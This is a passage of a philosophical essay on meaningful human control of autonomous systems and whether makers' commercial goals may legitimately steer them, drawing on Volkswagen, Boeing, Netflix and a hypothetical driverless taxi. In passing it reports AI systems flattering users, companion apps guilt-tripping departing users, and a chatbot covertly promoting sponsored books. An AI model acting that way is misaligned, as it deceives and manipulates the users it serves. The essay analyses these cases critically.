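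Any reason can have a distinct effect, but not every reason needs its own level. A driver's dislike of hills, for example, may change the route. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the scale as a continuous space, and say that dividing it into classes is useful but not necessary. The psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational tasks, while philosophers of action often use only proximal and distal intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think both models divide the same space for different purposes.

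Suryana's study shows that the divisions are hard to apply. Researchers independently sorted the experts' reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. One pair reached 0.77 for moral reasons, but agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The coders settled their differences by discussion. If trained researchers struggle to agree on the boundaries of the existing levels, adding another is unlikely to make the scale more precise.

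But optional classes are also easy to add. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that one can draw more or fewer distinctions to suit the context, and that one use of classes is to identify the agents behind the reasons. A commercial class would help an investigator who wants to know why a car took a detour, but not an engineer who is trying to keep the car in its lane.

**Commercial goals act at every distance at once.** This objection does the most damage. Conflicts on both sides make it look as if the maker must stand somewhere between users and the law, but a maker has reasons near the action as well as far from it. Imagine a driverless taxi whose maker earns a fee whenever the car takes a passenger past a certain shopping centre:

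| | Passenger | Maker | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the action | Turn left here | Drive past this shopping centre | Stop at this red light |
| Further away | Be home by seven | Collect fees from shops | Keep through traffic out of side streets |
| Furthest away | See more of the children | Make the company profitable | Protect people's lives |

The maker's goals form a column in this table, whereas a level is a row, or one stretch of the scale. Each column is a chain in which one explanation fits inside another, an idea taken from the philosophy of action. For example, the passenger wants to turn left because she wants to be home by seven, while the maker wants the route to pass the shopping centre because it wants the fee. Her plan to be home by seven is not part of the maker's plan to collect fees, so a single line from proximal to distal cannot represent both chains and keep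 them distinct.

**Giving commercial goals their own level may seem to endorse them.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio intend the scale for designing systems as well as assessing them. An engineer who sees "commercial goals" on a diagram of the reasons that a car should track may conclude that the car should track them, and a company could cite the diagram in its defence. Leaving commercial goals out also creates a problem, because they then enter the design under other names, such as "designers' reasons" or "user experience".

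### Describing a reason and giving it a vote

The worry about endorsement confuses two kinds of standing that a reason can have. A reason has standing in a description if we need it to explain what a system does, and in a decision if the system ought to give it weight. An investigator who lists a driver's drunkenness among the causes of a crash gives it only the first kind of standing.

Commercial goals clearly belong in descriptions. One cannot explain Volkswagen's software without mentioning the company's wish to sell diesels in the United States. Whether these goals should count in decisions depends on whether they correspond to normative reasons. A reason's place on the proximity scale does not settle this because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a reason at any distance can be normative or merely motivating.

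This distinction answers the fourth objection, as long as it is clear which kind of standing a diagram represents. The first four premises then hold, but the fifth does not. Anyone who describes a system needs to identify commercial goals, but labelling each reason with its holder is enough for that. The taxi's table does this with an extra column and keeps the rows in the same order. A separate level would add a claim about distance that is false of many commercial goals.

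### Where a commercial level would go

The difficulty becomes more serious when the scale is used to settle conflicts. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule procedure, a system responds to the most proximal reason that conflicts with no more distal one, so the position of a reason determines what it can override. Suppose that the taxi's passenger wants the quickest way home and that the route past the shopping centre takes six minutes longer. What the taxi does depends on where we put the maker's goal:

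| Position of the maker's goal | Order, most distal first | If no law covers paid detours | If the law forbids them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the law | Maker, law, passenger | Detour | Detour |
| Between the law and the passenger | Law, maker, passenger | Detour | Quickest route |
| Closest to the action | Law, passenger, maker | Quickest route | Quickest route |

Few people would defend the first position, in which nothing can stop the maker. The second lets the firm override the passenger wherever no norm forbids it, though it looks reasonable and matches the white paper's diagram, which puts designers between society and drivers. An unwritten norm against taking passengers out of their way may block the detour in the case of taxis, which have been around for a long time. But new products tend to arrive before people have settled on norms for them, and until they do, the firm would win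 every conflict with its users.

The second position also reveals a gap in the rules. Read literally, they exclude the passenger's plan even when the law forbids the detour, because the plan still conflicts with the maker's more distal goal. The table is based on the assumption that a reason the law has already blocked cannot block others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not need to state this assumption, because in their stories about Lucy and John nothing more distal conflicts with the overriding reason.

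The third position puts the law first, then the passenger, then the firm, which is presumably the order most passengers would want. But we then have to place the firm's wish for profit nearer to the action than the passenger's plan for the next half hour. Some commercial goals are that near, such as the fee for this detour, but an aim to make the company profitable within five years plainly is not.

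One might instead place each goal at its true distance. The goal of earning a fee for this detour would rank below the passenger's plan to be home by seven, but the goal of making the company profitable would rank above it, even though both commercial goals support the same detour. A firm could win almost any conflict by describing its aim in more general terms, and the passenger could respond in kind by saying that she wants to see more of her children. The route would then depend on who described their goal more generally, which is a poor way to choose it.

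The two stories suggest why distal reasons seemed to deserve priority. Lucy intended to drive straight on only because she wanted to get home safely, so a car that swerves around the wreck serves the purpose behind her intention. In John's case, the duty to rescue overrides his plan to go home because the law has authority over drivers, whether or not they care about it. Neither explanation covers the paid detour. The passenger is not travelling to make the taxi company profitable, and the company cannot make laws. Perhaps she gave it some authority when she accepted its terms of service, but that is a moral question, and measuring how distal the company's goals are would not answer it.

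How a reason influences a system's behaviour (its distance) is therefore a separate question from what it may override (its priority). This is an inference from applying the two rules to a firm, and neither Mecacci and Santoni de Sio nor Calvert and colleagues draw it. It is compatible with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, since they present the rules as one policy among several and leave open which reasons a system should track. But it means that the scale alone cannot justify any of those policies.

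The conclusion also holds when no firm is involved. A passenger who suddenly feels ill and wants the taxi to stop has a very proximal reason, and it should override her plan to be home by seven. At the distal end, not every widespread practice deserves to be followed. One of Suryana's experts thought automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers have unsafe habits. Another thought they should adapt to local conventions about who gives way. Dutch cyclists, for example, usually keep going until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, which people in California might consider wrong. Both kinds of practice are distal, but the experts gave them different weight because the roundabout habits are dangerous, while conventions about giving way help people coordinate.

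### When other people's reasons leave a choice open

Even if the law comes first, the passenger second and the maker last, a commercial goal can still decide what the taxi does. If the passenger doesn't care which way the car goes, the fee conflicts with no reason that is more distal, so under the rules the taxi drives past the shopping centre. This may seem a harmless way for a company to earn money. How often it would happen depends on how often users' reasons leave a choice open.

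Reasons very often underdetermine a choice, according to Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. This means that they show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Both may be good choices, and neither need be better. But they are not exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it would not.

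Kozlovski argues that existing accounts of tracking overlook such cases. Veluwenkamp's proposal to track only normative reasons does not help, because the good reasons may themselves leave the choice open. Designers could use the proximity scale to give every reason a "proximity value" and have the system calculate which one prevails, but many comparisons have no common unit, so they would have to invent one. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who must consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation when deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. A computer could assign a number to each consideration and add them up, but the total would only appear precise.

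This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters. One can rank reasons without a unit, as one can rank runners without a stopwatch. But a modified version of the criticism still applies, because if the more distal reason always prevails, the procedure returns an answer even when the reasons do not support one.

A taxi must take some route, so something has to settle these choices. Kozlovski describes two ways people might do this. One is to make a vague standard more precise. "The best way home" could mean the fastest route or the smoothest one, and once we pick a meaning, the answer follows. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when our existing reasons don't settle a choice, we can create a new reason for an option by committing ourselves to it. Someone who commits herself to music, for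 example, gains a reason to practise the clarinet. Kozlovski leaves it to future research whether either method could work in systems under meaningful human control.

A commercial goal could easily take the place of both. If "the best way home" has several acceptable meanings, the maker can adopt the one that earns the most money. No passenger could call the choice unreasonable, since each meaning was acceptable. For a taxi route, it hardly matters that the passenger did not choose the meaning herself, but it matters more when someone asks a chatbot whether to become a lawyer or a musician. On Chang's view, people shape their own lives by committing to an option in choices like this one, and a company that wants to sell law courses cannot make that commitment for them.

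Another reason to doubt that makers are free to settle the choices users leave open is that choices that are open one at a time may not be open as a series. In Baum and colleagues' example, the AI secretary has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as short notice or a full diary. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, a pattern that the head of the group would reject if she noticed it. A passenger may likewise be indifferent between two routes this evening but object to passing the same shopping centre on 200 evenings a year. Her reasons don't decide between the routes for one trip, but they can decide against a policy of passing the shopping centre, and a commercial goal that breaks every tie works as such a policy.

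The maker also has an incentive to treat options as tied when they are not. If the passenger slightly prefers the quieter route but has never said so, the software may treat her as indifferent, and a company that earns a fee on the other route has little reason to ask her.

Such influence is difficult to detect. Engagement data and crash reports reveal a commercial goal when it makes things worse for someone, but a goal that only breaks ties does not obviously harm anyone. The system's explanations may not reveal it either. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". Creaminess is a merit of bananas, but it does not explain why the system passed over the pear, which has merits of its own. A taxi could likewise tell its passenger that it chose a route because the road is smooth. This might be true even though a route without a fee was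 just as attractive and the fee decided the choice.

With higher stakes, this becomes a problem for responsibility. Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons would equally have allowed it to choose another. Kozlovski argues that to answer for the decision, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built into the software. If one of them favours the software company's business, she will not learn this from a list of the first patient's medical merits, even if the list is accurate. Some theorists would prefer systems to make no recommendation in such cases and leave the choice to the doctor. Kozlovski notes that this could make a system much less useful if such cases are common, and a maker would then have a commercial reason to let it recommend something anyway.

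## The argument that following the maker's reasons makes control legitimate

Responsibility is also the best argument in a maker's favour. If nobody controls a machine, there may be nobody to answer for the harm it does, whereas a machine that does what a company wants at least has a company behind it. A defender of makers could develop this thought as follows:

1. Some human must control an autonomous system, because otherwise a responsibility gap may open when it causes harm.
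2. The maker understands the system better than anyone else and can change it.
3. A system that follows the maker's reasons therefore has a controller whom others can identify.
4. Others can then hold the maker responsible for what the system does, so no responsibility gap opens.
5. Control that leaves no responsibility gap is legitimate.
6. A system that follows the maker's reasons, including its commercial goals, is therefore under legitimate control.

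"Legitimate" here means that the maker is entitled to steer the system towards its aim. The first four steps concern who has to answer for the system, and entitlement first appears in the fifth.

### What follows from knowing the system best

Tesla and Boeing knew the most about their systems, while drivers and pilots had to cope with the failures. Much of the argument's appeal is that this split disappears if the party that knows the system best also controls it and is accountable for it.

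But a company's knowledge may be scattered among its employees. The tracing condition requires the same person to have both knowledge and responsibility, so a large firm can fail it if its engineers understand the product but consider its use the sales department's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to identify who is responsible after an accident. A commercial goal can weaken that motivation. Several Volkswagen engineers understood the emissions software well enough to object to it in 2006, but the company used it anyway.

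Outsiders may also be unable to identify the controller. Veluwenkamp distinguishes between whether the right person is responsible for a harm and whether we know who that person is. Volkswagen's managers were responsible for the emissions software from the start, but regulators did not learn what it did until 2015. A system can follow a commercial goal closely while everyone outside the firm mistakes its behaviour for a technical fault. The third step therefore holds only if the maker is open about its goals.

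Knowing the system best also gives the maker duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on a collision avoidance system. A pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, because it may be too late once he is in the air. He cannot check everything himself, so the system's designers must not make such checks impossible or unreasonably hard. The pilots of the 737 MAX could not check how to override MCAS because Boeing had not told them it existed. Boeing's superior knowledge gave it a reason to inform them, but no right to decide for them that they could do without the training.

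### The commander's unlawful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves give an example of control without legitimacy. A military commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She uses it in an unlawful attack anyway to gain a military advantage, and she gets one.

They argue that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control. It responds to the commander's reasons, wrong as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her plan. She also understands what the weapon can do and that she is responsible for using it. There is no responsibility gap, but the attack is still wrong. Her control makes her position worse, because she might have had an excuse if the weapon had malfunctioned.

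The same is true of a manager who knowingly sells cars with software that cheats on emissions tests. The cars do what he wants, which is a reason to blame him but does not justify his aim. Tracking can therefore help to identify who is to blame without showing that the aim behind a system is acceptable, so the absence of a responsibility gap does not establish that control is legitimate.

A defender could reply that "legitimate" means only that somebody can answer for the system. The conclusion would then follow, but the commander's attack and Volkswagen's software would also count as legitimate control, so the argument would do little to help a company defend its goals.

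The example also raises a question about the definition of tracking, which refers to *moral* reasons. A wish to gain an advantage by breaking the law is not a moral reason in the ordinary sense. The strongest normative reasons counted against the attack, so if tracking concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes, the weapon does not track the relevant reasons, even though the commander is plainly responsible.

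A maker's commercial goal needs a separate defence whether tracking concerns motivating or normative reasons. If it concerns motivating reasons, a system can track a wish for profit, but this does not show that the wish is justified. If it concerns normative reasons, following a commercial goal counts as tracking only when the goal is already justified, so using tracking to justify the goal is circular.

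### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

The defender also assumes that we can find out who is responsible for a system by asking whose reasons it follows. Veluwenkamp's second argument questions this:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to the theory's supporters, the tracking condition plays an important role in this.
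3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. The theory is therefore incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is *agent-neutral* if it is a reason for anyone, and *agent-relative* if it depends on who someone is. Suppose I have a reason to visit my mother. If the reason is that she is *my* mother, it is agent-relative. If it is that a visit would create a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and I would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it equally. Classical utilitarians, who think we should always maximise happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

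To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines an account on which a weapon is under control whenever it chooses the option that kills the fewest people. This is an admirable aim, but if the weapon kills someone unjustly, the account does not identify who should be held responsible. For the second premise, he cites the theory's supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, say that identifying the bearers of reasons lets us determine which agents control a system, and to what extent.

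A self-driving car illustrates the third premise. Suppose the car responds to the fact that braking now would save a pedestrian. If that fact is a reason for everyone, it is equally a reason for the passenger, the designer and the lawmaker. So even if the car tracks it perfectly, we can't tell from that which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp describes three ways out:

- Supporters can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks this is costly, because it makes the theory incompatible with many versions of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions matter morally.
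- They can define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they then have to find another basis for the theory.
- They can give up the idea that tracking helps to assign responsibility. Tracking would only ensure that a system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds this the most plausible option.

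The first option may be easier to accept than he suggests. One can think that most reasons are agent-neutral and still accept that a promise gives a special reason to the person who made it. But his point would still hold whenever the relevant reason is agent-neutral, as the reason not to run someone over probably is.

A firm's wish for profit is its own, since Netflix wants revenue for Netflix and not for streaming services in general. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, we can therefore identify a particular controller of a system that follows this wish. If tracking concerns the reasons that justify the wish, that connection may disappear. If Netflix's revenue matters because it pays for programmes that people enjoy, a utilitarian will say that anyone who could promote that revenue has the same reason to do so.

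Veluwenkamp's preferred option weakens the defence of makers the most. If tracing alone determines who is responsible, a carmaker is equally responsible for its cars whether they follow only traffic law and their passengers' plans or also follow the company's commercial goals. Avoiding a responsibility gap is then no reason to let a system follow its maker's commercial goals.

### Whether the role of manufacturer helps

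Baum and colleagues defend the connection between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. For example, the head of a research group may instruct her AI secretary to keep the group's work confidential. The reason for confidentiality is *hers* because it enters the instructions through her role, even if it ultimately rests on considerations that apply to everyone. When the secretary follows that reason, we therefore know whose reason it is. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts their account to systems that act for someone with an identifiable role.

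Manufacturers also have roles that come with duties. Just as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm in the operating theatre, the provider of an AI system must supply one that people can oversee. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable when a user has given sensible instructions and the system fails to follow them because of how it was built.

They call a provider "answerable" when others can demand an explanation from it, which does not imply that it deserves blame. The provider can reply with a *justification*, which shows that it did nothing wrong, or with an *excuse*, which admits the wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. A person who uses an agent can be answerable without being at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even if she could not have foreseen the particular case. If the same holds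 for providers, OpenAI owed its users an explanation for the over-agreeable version of ChatGPT whether or not anyone there wanted it to flatter them.

This is a good account of what it takes to close a responsibility gap, and it shows again why closing one is not enough for legitimacy. People demand an answer because the answer might be inadequate. "It was good for business" is sometimes an adequate answer, but not simply because the maker is the right party to ask.

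Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. A user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The jury in the Benavides case had to divide fault between the driver, George McGee, and Tesla, but it did so to settle a legal question about damages. Morally, McGee's decision to reach for his phone does not reduce what Tesla has to explain about where Autopilot would operate.

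The appeal to roles works less well for the commercial goals themselves. Baum and colleagues say their account does not yet cover instructions from an institution rather than a person. One could apply it to individual managers, whose job gives them a reason to earn money for the company. That would tie the goal to particular people, but it would not settle how much the goal should count. The head of Volkswagen's engine development had a role-based reason to deliver a diesel that would sell in the United States, but that reason did not permit him to approve the cheating software.

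They adopt the philosopher Michael Hardimon's view of roles, which holds that role duties bind people partly because of the good that the surrounding institution does. A supervisor's duty to her students matters because supervision is valuable. If a manager's duty to pursue profit has authority in the same way, that authority comes from the good that markets do.

### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gives the best-known defence of the profit aim in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). He argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends the company's money on a social aim, such as reducing pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires, is spending money that belongs to the owners, customers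 or workers. The executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected him. Friedman thinks governments should make such decisions.

Friedman also argues from consent. In an ideal free market, nobody can force anyone else to trade, so people trade only when it benefits them. A company that makes money by selling people what they want therefore needs no further permission.

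This defence has limits. Friedman requires open and free competition "without deception or fraud", which rules out Volkswagen's software. The defence also relies on governments to set the rules, and companies can lobby over those rules, including those on carmakers' liability. The argument from consent covers only the parties to an exchange. The buyer and seller of a heavy car may both gain from the sale, but the people in a lighter car that it hits did not consent.

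The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a more detailed defence in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*. He starts by observing that competition is bad for the competitors. When two petrol stations undercut each other's prices, both earn less than if they had cooperated. Under everyday morality, the owners should think about how they would like being treated that way. We want them to compete anyway because other people benefit. Drivers get cheaper petrol, and everyone else can tell from competitive prices how scarce things are, which reduces waste.

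Heath thinks that some self-interested conduct is permissible because it benefits others, but only as long as it does. He compares this to sport. Training harder than one's rivals and taking steroids both force the rivals to do the same, but steroids damage everyone's health. Similarly, firms may compete by lowering prices, changing how much they produce or improving quality, but not by exploiting what buyers don't know. In 1994, an epidemic of lead poisoning in Hungary turned out to come from paprika that manufacturers had coloured with ground-up old paint. Once some of them did it, others had to follow to keep their place in the market.

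The economic case for profit-seeking is strongest under perfect competition, which requires, among other things, that buyers and sellers are equally well informed and that transactions do not harm outsiders without compensating them. No real market meets these conditions. Heath quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the theorem behind the case, as saying that the usual efficiency arguments for maximising profit do not apply when the conditions fail. Heath accuses Friedman of mistaking market competition for freedom from all moral constraint. This is a little unfair, since Friedman mentions ethical custom as well as law, but Heath does more to explain which customs a firm should respect and why.

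Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up Heath's market failures approach in the rule "Do not exploit market failures." They object that efficiency is not enough even in a perfect market. An outcome is efficient in this sense if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose that fashion turns from red apples to blue ones. Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, loses her income and starves, while Bob, who grows blue ones, gets richer. The outcome may still be efficient, because helping Ann would make Bob worse off.

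Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's theory demands either too much or too little of firms in real markets. If firms must act as they would under perfect competition, they need information that nobody has. If a deal only has to benefit both sides, the theory permits a lot of wrongdoing. Endörfer and Larue therefore propose that firms make mutually beneficial deals, do not discriminate, and do not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm.

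### Boeing and Netflix

Boeing wanted to sell the 737 MAX to airlines by sparing them the cost of simulator training. That goal is acceptable under Heath's theory, because an aircraft that pilots can fly safely with less training is a better product at a lower total price, and airlines would be right to prefer it.

The justification failed because the airlines lacked information that Boeing had. Boeing knew from its own simulator test how dangerous an unintended activation of MCAS could be, but it presented the software in a way that made regulators less likely to require training. The airlines thought they were getting a saving and did not know that it came with a risk. As in the paprika case, the product looked better than it was and buyers could not tell. The deal also put passengers at risk, although they had no part in it. They had dealt only with the airlines and could hardly have asked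 about the flight control software.

Competition did not protect them, and Boeing's strong rivalry with Airbus was one reason it was so anxious to avoid training requirements. A more competitive market might have made the temptation worse, since concealment wins sales as readily as quality when buyers cannot tell the difference. Boeing's goal of saving airlines money was acceptable under both Heath's rule and Endörfer and Larue's weaker one, but its way of pursuing that goal was not.

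Netflix's autoplay comes closer to passing. Viewers can see the countdown and cancel their subscriptions, and longer viewing has little effect on anyone outside the household. If viewers like not having to reach for the remote, autoplay improves the quality of the service, which is a fair way to compete.

Viewers know less than Netflix about how much autoplay adds to their viewing. In the Netflix trial, nearly all participants felt in control of how long they watched, even though autoplay lengthened their viewing. Competition may not correct this. People rarely choose a streaming service for its default settings, so a rival that switched autoplay off would win few customers.

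The viewers' preferences also pose a problem, because the theorem that connects competition with efficiency assumes that each consumer ranks the options completely and consistently. A viewer who at eight o'clock wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven wants another episode, is hard to describe with such a ranking. Unless we can tell which of the two is her real preference, we cannot say that the market has satisfied it.

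Whether autoplay is acceptable depends on which rule we apply. Under Heath's stricter rule, Netflix would struggle to defend putting the off switch only in the browser version's account settings, since this takes advantage of people who don't know where to look. Under Endörfer and Larue's rule, the test is whether the extra viewing foreseeably causes significant harm, and about 20 more minutes of television a day probably doesn't for most adults.

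### What buyers have agreed to

Consent might seem to make control legitimate where efficiency does not. If a customer accepts that a product serves its maker's interests, perhaps she has no complaint even when the market is imperfect.

But people can expect something without consenting to it. Heath takes an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, in which someone buying a used car expects the dealer to hide its defects. The dealer is still not entitled to deceive her, especially if she needs a car and the other dealers are no better. Likewise, a user who suspects that a free chatbot favours its sponsors has not thereby permitted it to recommend a flight at twice the price.

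The relationship the user thinks she has entered also matters. According to Heath, a seller in the market has no duty to promote the buyer's interests and may hold out for a higher price. Inside a firm, where one person acts on another's behalf, the duties are cooperative, and a manager must not treat the owners as opponents. Heath draws this line at the edge of the firm, but autonomous systems blur it. When a company sells a subscription to an AI assistant, it is bargaining with the customer, and she knows that it wants her money. When the assistant then books her flight, it is supposed to be acting for her. A lawyer may negotiate a high fee with a client but may not then take money from the other side, and the company's freedom to pursue its own interest in the sale likewise does not obviously extend to the booking.

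A customer can agree to a service that takes commissions, and may be glad to if it costs her less. Her consent can justify the maker's goal only if she knows about the commissions, has a reasonable alternative, and the harm falls on her rather than on a stranger. Consent at purchase covers only what the maker discloses then, while software can change for years afterwards. Volkswagen's customers, for example, could not have agreed when they bought their cars to the steering-wheel check that the company added later.

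## The argument that following the maker's reasons corrupts control

Someone can accept that a company is responsible for its product and still object to the reasons the product follows. The objection is that the maker's control is corrupted, because a system that should respond to the reasons of its users or the public responds to those of a business instead. This can mean that the product manipulates people, that it leaves them in the maker's power, or that it only appears to serve their reasons. Each charge depends on different premises, and one can apply to a product without the others.

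### Manipulation

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to people who act under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. A manipulated person's behaviour does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. The comparison concerns machines that nobody understands well enough to answer for. A critic of makers can turn it round and apply it to the people who use the machines:

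1. A person's action is her own only if she has taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces it.
2. When she acts through a product, or lets it choose for her, the product is part of that mechanism.
3. If the product follows a commercial goal she does not know about, she has not taken responsibility for that part of the mechanism.
4. What she does then responds to the maker's reasons and is not fully her own, as in manipulation.

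The first premise is Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, and the second is the step that lets the theory treat a drone as part of a commander's action. The third needs more care, because whether someone has accepted a method depends on what she believes about it. Someone who decides by tossing a coin takes responsibility for a fair toss, but not for a coin that a friend has secretly weighted. Similarly, a viewer who lets a feed pick the next video has accepted its method if she knows that it favours whatever keeps people watching, but not if she believes that it picks what she will be glad to have seen. She doesn't need to know how the ranking works to accept it, since nobody knows in detail how their own brain reaches a decision either.

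A system can fail in this way and still meet the theory's tracing condition. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who may work for the maker, so a feed can be traceable to a responsible manager while still biasing its users' choices.

A system also does not manipulate a user merely because she is unaware of the commercial goal it follows. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion, which offers her reasons she can assess, and coercion, which leaves her only one reasonable option, are usually not hidden. A nudge, which changes the setting in which people choose, is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a bias. Nutrition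 labels are not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, even though it is well meant.

Few of the cases from feeds and chatbots clearly meet this definition. The over-agreeable version of ChatGPT flattered people, but apparently nobody at OpenAI intended it to. Netflix's autoplay resembles the cafeteria because it relies on people's tendency to leave settings alone, but viewers can see its countdown.

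The companion apps that answered a goodbye with guilt or a teaser played on emotions more directly. Susser and colleagues describe Uber using a similar tactic on its drivers. When drivers try to leave the app, it reminds them of their progress towards an earnings goal. But users can often see through such messages, and some participants in the companion experiment were plainly annoyed. On this definition, a message that users see through is a failed attempt at manipulation, because people who notice an influence can take it into account.

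The e-book experiment, in which researchers told a chatbot to promote certain books and conceal the promotion, comes closer. The instruction was deliberate, and few participants could tell which books the chatbot was promoting. Whether the chatbot exploited a weakness depends on what it wrote, because it could also promote a book by describing its real merits, which would give participants reasons to choose it.

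Intention is especially hard to establish for systems that learn, because a company can intend an effect, such as longer visits, without choosing the weakness in users that the system exploits to produce it. If nobody at the company knows that the system is exploiting a weakness, "manipulation" describes what happens to the user better than what anyone at the company did.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation does harm even when the outcome is good, because it harms the process of deciding. An autonomous person can think her options through and acts for reasons she would endorse on reflection, and hidden influence undermines both. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even if a decorator would do it better. They allow that a benefit can sometimes outweigh the harm. Their charge applies to more than companies. A health ministry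 that used hidden tactics to make people exercise would harm them in the same way, although they would be more likely to benefit.

In their reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock object that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The e-book experiment offers a little evidence on both sides. Learning which books were sponsored had little effect on how many participants kept theirs, so they seem to have endorsed their choice. But they endorsed the book, not how they came to choose it, and people tend to keep what they already have.

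### Domination

A user may know exactly what a product does, and why, and still be unable to do anything about it. A second charge starts from this position:

1. Someone dominates another person if they can interfere in her choices and nothing forces them to respect her interests.
2. People depend on systems that the makers can change as they like.
3. Nothing forces the makers to respect those people's interests when they do so.
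4. The makers therefore dominate them, even if they never misuse their power.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, develops a charge of this kind from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Republicans point out that a slave whose master never interferes is still not free, since the master could start tomorrow. A wife in a sexist society who needs her husband's permission to see friends cannot make firm plans, because he may change his mind. Freedom does not require constant steering. Maas compares it to riding a horse. The rider need not intervene while the horse goes where she wants, provided that it would obey if she did.

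Tracking alone cannot rule out domination. Suppose a chatbot tracks its users' reasons because the company earns money from satisfied subscribers. If the company found a more profitable use for the chatbot, the tracking might stop. For republicans, it is not enough that a system responds to its users while that happens to be profitable; something must force the company to keep it responsive.

Maas discusses the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's account of Google, which first tried to give users the best possible search results and later used their data for personalised advertising. In Maas's reading, Zuboff thinks that users lost their freedom when Google started to exploit their data. Maas replies that they lost it earlier, when no law prevented Google from exploiting the data, because being subject to uncontrolled power is itself a loss of freedom. This is so even when a company behaves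 well. OpenAI quickly withdrew its over-agreeable update, for example, but users got the previous version back because OpenAI decided that they should.

The domination is more serious when people cannot easily leave. Maas thinks that people can avoid Google or Facebook and still manage reasonably well, but that they cannot do the same with the automated systems used in health care, the courts and public administration. Pedestrians are in a similar position with self-driving cars. Elaine Herzberg, killed by an Uber test car, did not have to be an Uber customer to be exposed to the company's decision about when the car should brake.

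The charge also appears in the work of Santoni de Sio, one of the founders of the tracking theory. In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024), he argues that AI may affect freedom at work, in daily life and in politics. He warns that employers gain new forms of control over workers, which can lead to domination and exploitation, and that technology companies may gain power to steer political debate. He treats the loss of control over one's own decisions, and of responsibility for them, as a separate risk. This separation makes sense because an employer can thoroughly dominate a worker through software that sets her hours while keeping firm control of that software.

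The third premise is too strong. Courts and regulators have punished Volkswagen, and juries have found against Meta and Tesla. But these decisions came years after the conduct, so they reduce the makers' unaccountable power without removing it. Openness does not remove it either, since, as Maas points out, a dictator may be quite open about how he will use his authority.

Another difficulty is determining who is dominated, and from what moment. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, a mugger in a park seems to dominate everyone who might walk there. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke answers that a mugger dominates only victims who have no redress, such as women whom the police would not take seriously, and that mugging anyone else is a crime but not domination. Maas draws on this answer and traces digital domination to an economic order that lets companies develop and release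 technology beyond public control.

If that is right, the charge is about unaccountable power rather than commercial goals. A charity with the same power would also dominate its users, while a profit-seeking company under effective public control would not. Commercial goals still matter because they give a powerful company a constant reason to use its power.

### Substitution

Volkswagen's diesels appeared to serve the public's interest in clean air while they followed the company's wish to sell cars. This suggests a third charge, that the maker's reason has secretly taken the place of another:

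1. People rely on a system because it appears to follow a reason of their own or of the public.
2. Where that reason and the maker's goal diverge, the maker's goal decides.
3. People who rely on the appearance do not take the precautions they would otherwise take.
4. They have therefore lost control that they believe they have, which is worse than knowing that they lack it.

Good results do not prove that a system follows its user's reasons, just as they did not prove that the image classifier could recognise wolves. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight, and a booking assistant recommends it because the airline is this week's sponsor. She gets what she asked for, but the assistant did not follow her reason, and next week it may recommend something else.

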